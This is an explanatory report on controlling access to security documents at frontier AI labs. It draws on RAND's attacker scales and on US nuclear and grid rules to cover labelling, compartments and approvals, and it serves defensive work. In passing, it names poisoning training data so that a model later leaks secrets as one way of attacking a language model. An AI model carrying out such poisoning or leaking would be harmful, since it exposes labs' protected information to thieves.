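# Controlling access to security documents at frontier AI labs

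## What security documents reveal and who wants them

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable artificial intelligence models. Training runs on clusters, which are halls full of specialised chips wired together to work as one machine. Training produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so labs protect their clusters, stored weights and buildings, and they produce many documents in doing so.

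A security document is one that describes how a lab builds, protects or tests its clusters, weight stores or facilities, or how someone could attack them. Staff need these documents to run and guard those systems, but the documents would also help anyone planning theft or sabotage. A lab therefore has to decide who may read each one and enforce that decision.

Labs publish little about how they control access to security documents. The public evidence consists mostly of press reports, general security standards, the practices of other industries and the work of outside researchers, much of it from RAND, a nonprofit research organisation in the United States. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out a scale of attackers and a matching scale of protection for weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends both scales to the know-how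 behind AI models. Neither work is specifically about security documents, which limits how far their findings apply here.

### Three groups of documents

Labs do not publish inventories of their security documents, but any large computing site produces much the same paperwork, which can be grouped by what it describes.

Documents on training clusters include network diagrams, administrator procedures and penetration-test reports. A network diagram shows which machines connect to which, and where traffic has to pass a checkpoint. An administrator procedure explains how staff log in to a system, restart it or recover it after a failure, and sometimes covers emergency accounts that skip the usual checks. A penetration-test report describes an attack that the lab commissioned, listing the weaknesses the testers found and usually the steps they took to get in. Until the lab fixes those weaknesses,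 an attacker could use the report as instructions for breaking in.

The sensitive records on weight storage show where each copy of the weights is kept, who holds the encryption keys and who has to approve a transfer. A thief would look first for a stray copy, such as a backup or a test copy, because it may have weaker defences than the main store, and the storage inventory shows which copies do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list additional, less secure copies of data as a route of attack, and link it to breaches at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, Uber and Heathrow Airport. The list of key holders is just as useful, because a thief can find and pressure one of them instead of trying to break the encryption.

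Facility documents include floor plans, guard schedules and maps of camera coverage. A floor plan might show that the server hall shares a wall with the loading bay. A guard schedule shows when shifts change, and a camera map shows which areas the cameras don't cover.

Without these documents, an intruder has to find everything out on the spot, by scanning machines and trying accounts on a network or by wandering through a building. Each attempt takes time, and each wrong one can set off an alarm. A real campaign usually combines several techniques in sequence, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, and a diagram or an inventory helps the attacker choose the next one. They recount that attackers once posed as janitors at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank to install keyloggers, devices that record what people type. A floor plan and a cleaning rota would help attackers plan that kind of intrusion.

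Security documents also name their authors, approvers, on-call engineers and contractors. The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted were most concerned about human intelligence, meaning bribery, extortion, seduction and conversation that draws out secrets. An attacker using any of these methods needs to know whom to target. Vendors' names matter too, since attackers breached the retailer Target through its heating and ventilation contractor. Neither RAND study measured how much time or money a stolen document saves an attacker. That it saves some is a fairly safe inference from how such operations run.

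### Need-to-know, least privilege and compartments

Under the need-to-know rule, a person may read a document only if a current task requires it, whatever their rank or clearance. The rule excludes an engineer who needed the network diagram last spring but no longer does, and a vice-president who wants to see it but has no task that requires it.

Least privilege is the broader rule that every person, account and program gets only the permissions its task requires. It covers who can edit, print or download a file, or let others read it, as well as who can open it.

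A compartment is a named set of documents with its own handling rules and list of authorised readers. Compartments become stricter at each level of RAND's scale for know-how, from informal sharing habits to physically separate facilities.

Suppose a contractor replacing a power unit in one server hall needs that hall's circuit drawing for the week of the job. Under need-to-know, he has no access to the camera map. Least privilege lets him view the drawing but not save a copy. If each hall's drawings are a separate compartment, a thief who steals his login gets only that hall's circuits.

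### Five capacities of attacker

How strict these rules should be depends on who is trying to get around them. RAND sorted hostile operations into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand operations of the same-numbered capacity. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the capacities unchanged and matched insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, to them in the same way.

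| Capacity | Roughly comparable to | Time and budget for one operation | Who runs such operations | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security expertise and no prior infrastructure or access | Several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; skilled hackers attacking at random | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person with their own attack infrastructure | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority jobs | SL2 |
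| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals with major infrastructure, or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | Several months, up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, with state help such as legal cover and intercepted communications | A year, up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
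| OC5 | 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public | Several years, up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states put first | SL5 |

The capacities classify operations rather than actors, so one actor can operate at several levels. The leading cyber powers can each run an OC4 operation more than 100 times a year, but they reserve OC5 for a handful of targets. Each capacity includes everything below it. OC3 covers both outside gangs and employees. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a comparable investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. Insiders are harder to stop with document controls because they may already be authorised to read the documents.

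The security levels do not guarantee protection, and the claims are weaker at the top. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" criminal syndicates or insiders, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations. The evidence is also weaker for more capable attackers. RAND interviewed 32 experts and found that they agreed much more about attackers up to OC3 than about those above. Many of the national security specialists among them said that the vast majority of the most highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

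Security documents probably matter most to attackers in the middle of this scale. A hobbyist who attacks at random has no plan that a network diagram could improve. An OC5 operation has the years and the people to reconstruct the diagram itself, though a stolen copy would still lower its risk of discovery. A single professional with a few weeks, or a gang with a few months, may spend much of that time learning how the network is laid out, so having the diagram could determine whether the attempt is worth making. This conclusion follows from the budgets in the table, but RAND does not draw it.

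Both RAND works deal with theft, and the 2026 one covers damage to systems only where it relates to secrecy. A saboteur trying to stop a cluster would want its power and cooling drawings, not the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of more than 20 leaders and experts, whose top priority was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets. The paper also describes the state threats to labs as more than any one company can handle. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to labs, and the paper discloses that the firm could profit from the paper's recommendations.

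### Why documents are harder to hold than weights

RAND estimated that frontier model weights take up terabytes of storage and expected their size to make copying easier to monitor or prevent. A lab can limit how fast data leaves the weight store, so that a theft takes long enough for someone to notice.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Copying it over a link limited to 1 megabit (10⁶ bits) per second takes 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds, about 185 days. A thief who first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would still need 46 days. The limit has to cover every route out, and it does nothing against a person who carries off the drives.

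A network diagram might take up 1 megabyte, or 8 million bits. Sending it over the same link, at 1 million bits per second, takes 8 seconds. To make the transfer take 185 days, the lab would have to limit the link to half a bit per second, which is too slow for anyone to work over.

A reader can leak the diagram without sharing the link, by photographing the screen, sketching the diagram from memory or describing it to someone. RAND made the same observation about a model's architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together, which is small enough for an engineer to remember. Sensitive information is also easy to see in ordinary offices. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite experiments from 2016 at 46 companies in eight countries, in which hired testers tried to capture sensitive information just by looking. They succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts, and 49 per cent of the attempts took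 less than 15 minutes. The companies were not AI labs, so the figures only indicate the risk in offices generally.

Security documents are harder to protect from copying than model weights, whatever technical limits a lab imposes. Hardly anyone who uses a model needs to read its weights, so the lab can keep them on a server, let programs send questions and return answers, and block copying almost everywhere else. But a document is useful only when someone reads it, and reading it copies some of its contents into the reader's memory.

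The same fact about a cluster may appear in a diagram, a slide deck based on it, a chat thread about the slides and the memories of everyone who attended the meeting. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe this problem for training recipes. A recipe may exist as code, as internal documentation and as knowledge in its developers' heads, and each form is open to a different kind of theft. They therefore defined a whole security posture for each level rather than trying to assign a particular control to each type of know-how.

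### The objection from Kerckhoffs's principle

A sceptic could reply that a lab this worried about its diagrams is worrying about the wrong thing. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures a full description of it, as long as the key remains secret. Engineers have since applied Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure when the attacker knows its design, well beyond ciphers.

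On this view, somebody will eventually leak the network diagram, because too many people handle it and some of them will leave for other jobs. If attackers can breach the cluster once the diagram is out, the fault lies in the cluster, and the money spent on hiding the diagram should have gone into fixing that fault. Secrecy can also weaken security, because fewer engineers see the design and spot its flaws, and managers who trust in secrecy may put off repairs.

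Much of this objection is right, but it goes further than Kerckhoffs's principle. Under the principle, a lab should not depend on a design staying secret, but it may still keep the design confidential. Kerckhoffs also kept the key secret, and a key suits that role because its owner can easily change it. Much of the information in security documents is similarly easy to change, such as this month's guard schedule, the names of the key holders, or a weakness that testers found on Monday and engineers will fix on Friday.

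A good cipher stays secure even against someone who knows how it works. Nobody can design a building that way, because cameras have blind spots and guards change shifts. A thief without the plans has to watch the site for days or weeks to learn these details, and somebody may notice him during that time. Keeping the plans secret therefore delays him, but the delay is useful only if the lab has people and systems that use it to catch him.

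The lab can test each document by supposing that a thief already has it. If the attack would still fail, or would at least raise an alarm, restricting the document gives a working defence more time. If the attack would succeed, secrecy is the only protection left, and the lab needs to fix the weakness however well it guards the document. This test fits the defence in depth that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues build into their levels, where several independent controls back one another up. RAND offers one example of where to draw the line between publishing and withholding. It publishes its catalogues of attacks and defences but accepts that labs hold security information they cannot responsibly share outside.

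### How far the research on know-how carries over

The 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, published on 20 July, is the closest thing to research on security documents at AI labs. It began with a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty specialists took part, ten in person and ten through written submissions. Before the workshop, they filled in worksheets on which attacks were feasible and which defences were effective. The researchers converted yes-or-no ratings into a five-point scale and calculated "gap scores", which compare attackers' perceived capability with the perceived strength of the defences. They also held eight 45-minute interviews and searched the literature for documented cases.

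The study lists 44 attack vectors, each a single technique for getting at know-how. It counts 38 as inherited from the 2024 work and six as new. Five of the new ones involve people watching, listening or talking: surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, looking over a shoulder, coaxing secrets out in conversation, and the knowledge that former employees take with them. The sixth is poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets. The count of 38 is not exact, because the 2026 list has no separate entry for password cracking, which the 2024 list had, and it adds leaks through AI coding assistants without marking them as new.

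These are the judgements of a small group, not a count of thefts at AI labs. Security engineers and security leaders were well represented, but only one participant had expertise in AI research and one in AI safety. The text refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix is about compartments, so outsiders cannot check how strongly the group agreed on any one technique. Participants also disagreed about physical protection, which bears directly on facility documents. Some with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that shielded and soundproofed rooms were worth the cost, while most of those from the intelligence world thought them essential against states.

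The larger caution is that RAND's findings concern algorithmic insights, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define as techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some cluster documents may fit this definition if they explain how a lab trains a model efficiently across thousands of chips. Most security documents, such as guard schedules, do not fit it, so RAND's findings apply to them only by analogy.

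Security documents leak in much the same ways as know-how. Both are compact, many people need them for ordinary work, and they sit in shared drives, chats, printouts and memories. A stolen training recipe is of little use to a thief without chips and engineers, and a stolen floor plan is of little use to one who cannot mount a break-in, but either thief can sell what he took to someone who can use it.

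The comparison between security documents and training methods is weaker on how long the secret keeps its value and how widely it applies. The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers. A rival who stole it before publication could have used it on every model they trained afterwards. A floor plan helps with only one building, unless the lab repeats the design elsewhere. A lab can also make much of what its security documents reveal worthless by changing locks, keys and guard schedules and moving cameras, but it can't do the same for a leaked training method. Walls, cable routes and power feeds fall in between, because a lab can rarely afford to move them, and drawings of them may stay accurate for as long as the building stands.

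## Listing and classifying the documents

A lab can only restrict the documents it knows about, so it has to start by listing them. RAND's measures for protecting know-how and the US rules for nuclear plants and electricity grids suggest a five-step procedure. Staff find the documents, name an owner for each, ask what a capable attacker could do with it, assign a classification label, and set a date to review the label. The label shows how sensitive the document is and so how readers must handle it.

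### Finding the documents and their owners

Official diagrams and procedures are easy to find because somebody filed them, but copies and fragments are harder to find. An engineer pastes part of the network diagram into a wiki page and later into a slide deck. A maintenance ticket records that a badge reader has failed and that the guards are leaving the door unlocked until Thursday. A comment in a script names the emergency account for use when the login server is down. Somebody photographs the whiteboard after a design meeting and posts the picture in chat. Some material is outside the lab, such as configuration files that engineers have uploaded to an equipment maker's support portal to get help with a fault.

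US electricity companies have to protect information about the computers that run the grid. They controlled it by managing access to designated storage locations, according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Letter Order Approving Reliability Standards CIP-004-7 and CIP-011-3* (2021). Vendors then began moving their ticketing and work-management systems to the cloud. *BCSI Revisions* (2022), published by ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that oversee grid standards, links the industry's request for new rules to that move. A lab that lists only its approved folders would likewise miss sensitive information in tickets. It should decide what kinds of information to protect and then look for them wherever staff work.

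Searching for the names of halls, storage systems and security suppliers will turn up many copies. Asking each on-call team which pages it opens during an outage will turn up more, including those with unhelpful titles. Both methods will miss most copies in private messages and paper notebooks, so the list will never be complete.

Each document needs one named person as its owner, rather than a team mailbox, because the owner has to make decisions about it. The best choice is usually the person who runs the system the document describes. That person knows what has changed since the author wrote it, and the author may have left the project.

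### From the attacker's question to a label

The owner then asks what a capable attacker could do with the document. Unless the lab defines "capable", owners will assume different attackers, from amateurs to foreign intelligence services. RAND's OC3, which covers criminal gangs and insiders, is a reasonable choice because formal classification first appears at the corresponding level, ISL3. The owner records which steps of an attack the document would shorten and how quickly the lab could change what the document reveals.

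For ISL3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a formal policy with three sample labels: "internal", "restricted" and "highly restricted". Its criteria should reflect the competitive harm and security risk of disclosure. The label then helps determine who approves access, which compartment the document joins, and whether it needs special storage or logging. The researchers do not define the three labels, and they wrote the measure for know-how. A guard schedule has no competitive value, so an owner who averaged the two criteria would label it too low. For security documents, the security risk should set the label, and competitive harm may raise it but should not lower it.

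A lab also needs a fourth label, for documents that visitors may read. The criteria below are one way to fill in RAND's outline. The watermarks, secure repositories and small number of paper copies come from the study's document-handling measure, and the requirement to lock papers away comes from its clean-desk rule.

| Label | What an outsider could do with the document | Who may read it | Handling | Review at least every |
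|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Nothing he could not do after an ordinary visit | Anyone, including visitors | No limits | Two years |
| Internal | Learn facts that help only alongside others | All staff | Keep in systems the lab has approved | Two years |
| Restricted | Save days of scouting or avoid an alarm, but still face working defences | Staff with a current task | Secure repository, watermark, few paper copies, all locked away after use | One year |
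| Highly restricted | Get past a defence directly, or find a copy of the weights | People whom the owner has approved by name | As for Restricted, plus a record of every opening and no copies without the owner's consent | Three months |

### Writing a classification guide

Two careful people can disagree about whether a document saves an attacker days or hours. A classification guide settles most such cases in advance by listing facts that a document might contain and giving each one a label. Whoever labels a document checks which of those facts it contains and applies the highest of their labels.

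Without a classification guide, two engineers may give different labels to the same slide deck about expanding a cluster. One sees a budget presentation and labels it Internal. The other notices that slide 9 shows which machines can reach the weight store and labels it Restricted. If a guide lists network routes as Restricted, both engineers check the deck for routes, find them on slide 9 and choose that label.

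A useful row also gives the reason for the label and the event that ends the restriction. For example: "Location of any copy of model weights, including backups and checkpoints. Highly restricted, because a thief will look for the least protected copy. Ends when the lab deletes that copy." If no row fits, the owner goes back to the attacker's question and adds the answer to the guide, so the next person doesn't have to work it out again.

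A lab will have to write some of these rows from scratch. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think-tank survey of widely used security standards, found that they leave a gap in defining weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical data. Engineers save checkpoints during training so that they can restart a long run, but the survey notes that each one is also a portable copy of the model. A guide that mentioned only "weights" could lead someone to label a page of checkpoint locations as routine storage notes.

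### What the nuclear and grid rules offer

Two sets of US rules already restrict security descriptions that the government has not classified as secret. Both have had to define which documents they cover, though neither was written for AI labs.

The nuclear rules protect a category called Safeguards Information. *Protection of Safeguards Information* (Code of Federal Regulations, title 10, section 73.21) requires anyone who produces, receives or acquires this information to protect it, "whether or not a licensee" (as reproduced by FindLaw). A lab that received a nuclear plant's security drawings while planning a data centre next door would therefore have to protect them too.

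Section 73.22 of the Code of Federal Regulations works much like a classification guide. It lists alarm layouts, patrol routes and schedules, lock combinations, the arrival times of response forces, and the parts of inspection reports that disclose uncorrected defects. It also covers drawings of the physical security system if the public could not easily work out what they show. The last item on site protection is broader and requires judgement, covering analyses whose disclosure would significantly raise the likelihood of theft or sabotage.

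A reader must have an established need to know, undergo a criminal history check by the Federal Bureau of Investigation, and be found trustworthy and reliable through a background check or other approved means. The rules exempt some occupations from the checks. Every page carries a mark, and the first page also gives the name, title and organisation of the person who decided that the document qualifies, with the date of the decision. A lab could adopt the same first-page format immediately, with very little effort or expense.

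The rules also have a lighter tier, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed in 2005. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Safeguards Information—Modified Handling* (section 73.23) applies it to research and other non-power reactors with less dangerous material. This tier covers nearly the same documents, but staff can keep papers in a locked file drawer instead of a locked security container. They can also work on the site's own computers with a password or encryption, whereas the stricter tier generally requires machines cut off from any network that unauthorised people can use. The handling depends on what could go wrong at the site as well as on the type of document. A lab could likewise give the camera map of a weight-storage building a higher label than that of a sales office.

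The grid standards, which the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and FERC approves, start from a definition rather than a long list. NERC's *CIP Definitions* (2024) gives the current definition alongside its planned replacement. The current definition covers information about the grid's control computers that someone could use to gain unauthorised access or pose a security threat. Its examples include collections of network addresses, network topology and non-public security procedures. It excludes items that are harmless by themselves, such as a device name or one address without context. This exclusion is worth copying because a cautious employee might otherwise restrict every email that mentions a server.

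The standard on information protection, CIP-011-3, requires each company to run a documented protection programme, and Mejia (2026), in *CIP-011-3 R1*, presents it as an area of audit focus for this year. A companion standard, CIP-004-7, decides who may read the information. Barber (2026), in *2026 CMEP IP Risk Element*, summarises its terms:

- The company authorises access in advance, on a business need that it determines itself.
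- It checks at least every 15 calendar months that each person still needs the access.
- It removes access by the end of the next calendar day after a termination.

Under this standard, a person has access only if they can both obtain and use the information. A cloud provider that stores encrypted files but holds no key would not have access. If a lab keeps its tickets in a vendor's system, the vendor would have access only if it could read them.

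FERC (2026) approved a successor to these rules, CIP-011-4.1, in March and allowed companies to adopt it early. It takes effect on 1 July 2028, according to ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026). The definition changes little. It still excludes single items that are harmless on their own, and it adds security information about computing hardware that several systems share.

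The nuclear list is the better starting point for a lab writing its first guide, because it covers buildings and guards as well as computers and leaves less to each company's judgement. The lab can then use the grid definition to limit what the guide covers.

### Six documents labelled

The table applies the four labels to six documents from an imaginary lab.

| Document | What it would give an attacker | Label | When the owner reconsiders |
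|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster network diagram | The routes to the weight store and the defences along them | Restricted | When engineers redesign the network |
| Key-recovery procedure | A way to get encryption keys outside the normal approvals | Highly restricted | When the lab replaces the procedure |
| Guard schedule | The hours with the fewest guards | Restricted | When the shift pattern changes |
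| Penetration-test report | Working instructions for a break-in | Highly restricted | When the lab has fixed every finding |
| Supplier list | Companies to impersonate or break into | Internal | When entries start to show what each supplier can enter |
| Fire evacuation plan | Exits and corridors that any visitor can see | Open | When the building changes |

Engineers consult the network diagram every day. If it were classified higher, which is arguably justified, each of them would need individual approval, and some would draw their own versions without the classification label.

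The key-recovery procedure has to be readable when the systems that normally hold it have failed, so the owner might approve keeping one paper copy in a safe. Passwords and codes should be kept elsewhere, so that a thief who gets the procedure learns the steps but can't yet carry them out.

A lab should keep its guard schedules controlled until it changes the shift pattern. If the rota repeats every four weeks, last month's copy is as useful as this month's. The stricter nuclear tier deals with a similar problem in shipment schedules by keeping them controlled until 10 days after the last shipment of a current series. The lighter tier allows release 2 days after a single shipment is complete.

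A penetration-test report can still be harmful after its findings are fixed. Before a corrected defect is disclosed, the nuclear rules call for an assessment that considers the effect on other plants with similar security systems. A lab with three halls built to one design should check all three for the same defects before it lowers the report's label.

### When harmless documents combine

Labelling documents one at a time misses aggregation, where several harmless documents reveal something sensitive when read together. Suppose a lab has two lists, both labelled Internal. The facilities team's list gives the location of each machine by serial number, and it places machine 7731 in rack 14 of hall 3. The finance team's register, used for counting software licences, records what each machine does, and its entry for machine 7731 is "weight backups". Neither list alone shows where the backups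 are, but anyone with both can find the rack that holds a copy of the weights. The guide classifies that location as Highly restricted.

The lab can avoid raising the label on both lists by removing a detail that readers don't need. Finance needs to count licences but doesn't need the words "weight backups", so replacing them with "storage" solves the problem. If both details are necessary, the lab can give the two lists to different readers.

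A practical way to find such pairs is to start with the facts that the guide marks Highly restricted, ask which pieces of information would together reveal each one, and look up where staff keep those pieces. This will catch the obvious combinations and miss some less obvious ones, but inspecting every combination is impractical. A collection of *n* documents contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 documents make 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million sets of three.

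The inventory is itself an aggregate and should be Highly restricted. Even if it holds only titles, locations and owners, a thief could use it to find the most useful documents and work out whom to approach for them.

Both sets of US rules account for this effect. The grid definition excludes a single address without context but includes a collection of addresses. The nuclear rules require care to ensure that a document released from control cannot be combined with other unprotected information to reveal what is still protected. A lab should check for the same risk whenever it lowers a document's label.

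### The evacuation plan

The fire evacuation plan is the hardest of the six documents to label. It may show an intruder the quickest way out of the server hall, but it has to be posted where staff, contractors and visitors can read it, because someone may die in a fire if the lab restricts it.

The test used in nuclear security, whether the public can easily discern the information, resolves most of the conflict between fire safety and secrecy. A visitor who walks down a corridor sees the exits, stairs and extinguishers, so a plan that shows only these reveals little. The plan does not need to name the hall that stores the weights or show cameras and guard posts. A separate Restricted procedure can cover the sensitive part of the lab's fire planning, such as which doors unlock when the alarm sounds and where guards stand during an evacuation.

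Security staff should never remove an escape route from the posted plan. If an intruder could set off the alarm and walk into the server hall through an unlocked fire door, anyone who watches a drill can find that out, so the lab has to guard the door rather than try to hide it.

### Too many high labels

Owners have a reason to label documents too high, because they will be asked to explain a low label if a document leaks but will rarely hear complaints about a high label that slowed a colleague down. Over time most documents become Restricted, and readers can no longer tell from the label which ones need care. Approvers who face dozens of requests a day start to approve them all. Staff who can't wait retype the part they need in a chat message, which has no label. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect noticeable constraints on daily work from ISL3 upwards, so a lab at that level should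 plan for these workarounds.

Having two people separately label the same 100 documents can reveal the problem. Suppose each marks 90 of them Restricted and 10 Internal, and they agree on 86. That figure makes the guide look better than it is, because they would agree on about 82 if they assigned labels at random in the same proportions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Most of their agreement comes from using one label for nearly everything. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, divides the 4 points they gained by the 18 they could have gained, which gives 0.22 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

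Expiry dates are the easiest remedy. The owner ties each label to an event where possible, such as the repair of a fault, and adds a calendar date in case nobody notices the event. When the date arrives, the owner should have to give a reason for renewing the label. Letting it lapse automatically would be risky, because an old floor plan may still be accurate. If the owner doesn't respond, the document should keep its label and the owner's manager should decide whether to renew it.

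A challenge procedure helps with labels that were wrong from the start. Any reader can ask the owner to raise or lower a label, and the owner answers within, say, five working days. If they still disagree, someone outside the owner's team decides. The existing label applies in the meantime. The nuclear rules are more cautious about removing protection. Only the NRC, someone with its approval, or someone who has consulted the person or organisation that made the original determination can decide to remove it. The name on the first page shows whom to consult.

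Labelling paragraphs instead of whole files keeps one sensitive passage from restricting everything around it. If slide 9 is the only Restricted slide in the deck, its author can remove it and share the rest as Internal, after checking that the other slides don't reveal the routes. The method is slow because someone has to judge every paragraph, and again after each edit. Even the nuclear rules require it only for cover letters in correspondence with the NRC. A lab should probably use it only for long documents with many readers, where one Restricted page would otherwise shut out hundreds of people.

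## Dividing documents into compartments and deciding who needs to know

A classification label sets the rules for handling a document but doesn't determine who should read it. A lab may mark both its key-recovery procedure and its latest penetration-test report Highly restricted, yet the staff who recover keys have no reason to read the test report. If one permission opened every document with that label, one stolen account with that permission would expose them all. Compartments avoid this by giving each set of documents its own list of readers.

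Compartments limit what an attacker gets from one break-in. They also reduce the number of employees who know everything, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out. The specialists they consulted strongly agreed that protecting know-how requires compartments. The study lets each lab decide how many compartments to have and what goes in them, but generally advises drawing boundaries where people's access needs differ or where information takes a different form, such as code, documents or memory.

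### Where to draw the boundaries

A lab can divide its security documents by system, by site or by attack path.

Dividing documents by system gives the training network, the weight store and the badge readers a compartment each. This matches how engineers work, so most of them need access to only one or two compartments. But a system can span several buildings, and a single compartment for the weight store would hold documents describing every copy of the weights in every hall.

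Dividing documents by site puts everything about hall 3 in one compartment, which is convenient for guards and electricians. But a single corrupt person with access to that compartment could give a thief the hall's network diagram, guard schedule and camera map.

Dividing by attack path means choosing an attack and separating the documents an attacker would need to carry it out. To steal a backup of the weights from hall 3, a thief has to know which rack holds it, how to get past the guards and how to obtain the encryption key. If those facts are in three compartments with different readers, a thief who corrupts one reader learns only one of them. This method is the most protective, but it is also the most awkward to run because attacks don't follow the boundaries between teams.

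The methods work best together. A lab can start by dividing documents by system, since that produces the fewest requests, and then split by site any compartment that has many readers. Next, it can list the documents needed for each of the three or four attacks it fears most, and check whether any compartment or any single reader has the full set for any one attack. If the weight-store compartment holds both the rack locations and the key-recovery procedure, for example, the lab should move one of them.

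Repeated requests for access show where a boundary is in the wrong place. If the storage team asks for the same cooling drawing every week, the drawing probably belongs in the storage compartment, or the team needs only one fact from it that could safely be kept outside both compartments.

### Deciding a request

Someone outside a compartment who wants information from it should have to name the task they need it for. A role, such as "I work on storage", would justify access to almost anything about storage. If the request is "I'm replacing the switches in hall 3 on 12 March and need to know how many can be off at once", the approver also knows what to release.

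The approver then looks for the least information that would be sufficient. Often a one-sentence answer is enough. If not, the requester may get a single page or a sanitised summary, which answers the question without the protected detail. Only someone who will need the documents repeatedly should join the compartment. The requester may be given too little, because a person who hasn't seen a document may not know what to ask about it. Whoever prepares the information should therefore find out what the requester plans to do and add any warning relevant to that plan.

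The person who approves access to a compartment should be outside the requester's line of management. A manager wants the team's work finished and has little reason to refuse, and an attacker who had recruited that manager could use him to admit others. The compartment's owner doesn't have the team's deadline to meet, so the owner should decide on access. The manager should confirm that the task is real, because he knows this better than the owner does. If the owner is also the requester's boss, a deputy from another team can decide.

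Every approval needs an expiry date tied to the task. Without one, an engineer who replaced switches in March will still have access in November. The lab should also set a deadline for answering access requests, perhaps one working day, because people who wait longer will ask a friend in the compartment instead.

The approvals together make up the authorisation list, the record of which named people may enter a compartment, who approved them and until when. A few entries for a weight-store compartment might look like this:

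| Reader | May open | Task | Approved by | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage engineer | All documents | Runs the weight store | Compartment owner | 30 June, unless renewed |
| On-call engineer | Key-recovery procedure | Covers the key service | Compartment owner | 14 April, when the rota ends |
| Electrician | Rack layout of hall 3, view only | Replaces a power unit | Owner's deputy | 20 March |

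A real list would name each reader and approver. An entry such as "storage team" would give access to everyone who later joined the team, without anyone deciding that they should have it.

### RAND's ladder from ISL2 to ISL5

RAND's steps for dividing information into compartments start at ISL2, because a lab at ISL1 is still putting basic security in place. RAND wrote them for know-how, but they can also apply to security documents.

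| Level | What the lab does to separate compartments | What makes the separation hold |
|---|---|---|
| ISL2 | Managers share sensitive work only with people who need it, without formal compartments | Habit and judgement |
| ISL3 | Each compartment has a written description, an authorisation list, a codeword, its own confidentiality agreement and training; the lab logs and monitors transfers | Written rules and login systems |
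| ISL4 | Each compartment has separate encryption keys, shares few or no databases and file systems with others, and undergoes an independent security assessment | Cryptography |
| ISL5 | The most sensitive compartments have their own staff, isolated buildings and suppliers, and two people carry any transfer by hand | Physical distance |

Access control at ISL2 depends on managers. Sharing is restricted by default, and anyone who wants to share more widely has to justify it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place authorisation lists at ISL2 in their overview of the levels but at ISL3 in their detailed descriptions. A list of names takes little effort to keep, so a lab at ISL2 might as well start one.

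At ISL3, the lab writes down the boundaries of each compartment and gives it a codeword that reveals nothing about its contents, such as HERON rather than WEIGHT-BACKUP. Staff use the codeword in tickets, access settings and agreements so they can refer to the compartment without describing it. The list that matches codewords to subjects is itself sensitive. Other clues can still reveal what a codeword is meant to hide, and codenames have not always kept the identities of data-centre clients secret.

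Readers also sign a confidentiality agreement that gives the codeword, the handling rules and the consequences of passing information to another compartment. The confidentiality terms in an ordinary employment agreement mostly cover disclosure to outsiders, so staff could easily think they may discuss anything with colleagues. Software enforces the authorisation lists, and the lab regularly checks them against the permissions people actually have. The lab also uses transfer logs to spot patterns, such as someone copying material from several compartments into one folder.

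ISL4 assumes that an attacker will take over some of the lab's systems. If each compartment has its own keys, an intruder who controls every server in one still can't read another's files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard this separation as the main structural defence against an employee planted by a foreign state. It confines the spy to one compartment, although he can still leak what he is entitled to read there.

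At ISL5, no one works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments at a time. Moving to another requires a formal review and sometimes a cooling-off period. The buildings take years to plan and accredit, and some of the measures may be impossible without government help.

A lab can protect different assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might protect its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2 if it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights. A document describing the design of the weight store is an awkward case because its main value is in helping someone steal the weights. Holding it at ISL2 when the store is built for SL4 would leave the plans much easier to steal than the weights.

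### One fact from the weight-storage design

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the ladder with an invented researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how it affects another team's secret training recipe. The same steps apply to a hypothetical reliability engineer, Marsh, whose job is to keep systems running. She has to replace the network switches that serve the weight store, and needs to know how many can be off at once before the weights become unreachable. The answer is in the weight-storage design, which also includes the location of every copy of the weights and the route to each.

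At a lab with no controls, Marsh asks in chat, and a colleague pastes the whole design into a channel that dozens of people can read. She saves it to her laptop. A thief who gets into the laptop, or into any of those people's accounts, can use the design to find the weights.

At ISL1 the chat is encrypted and the login system requires a second proof of identity, but every employee can open the storage team's folder. Marsh reads the full design there. An attacker who tricks any employee into giving up a login could read it too.

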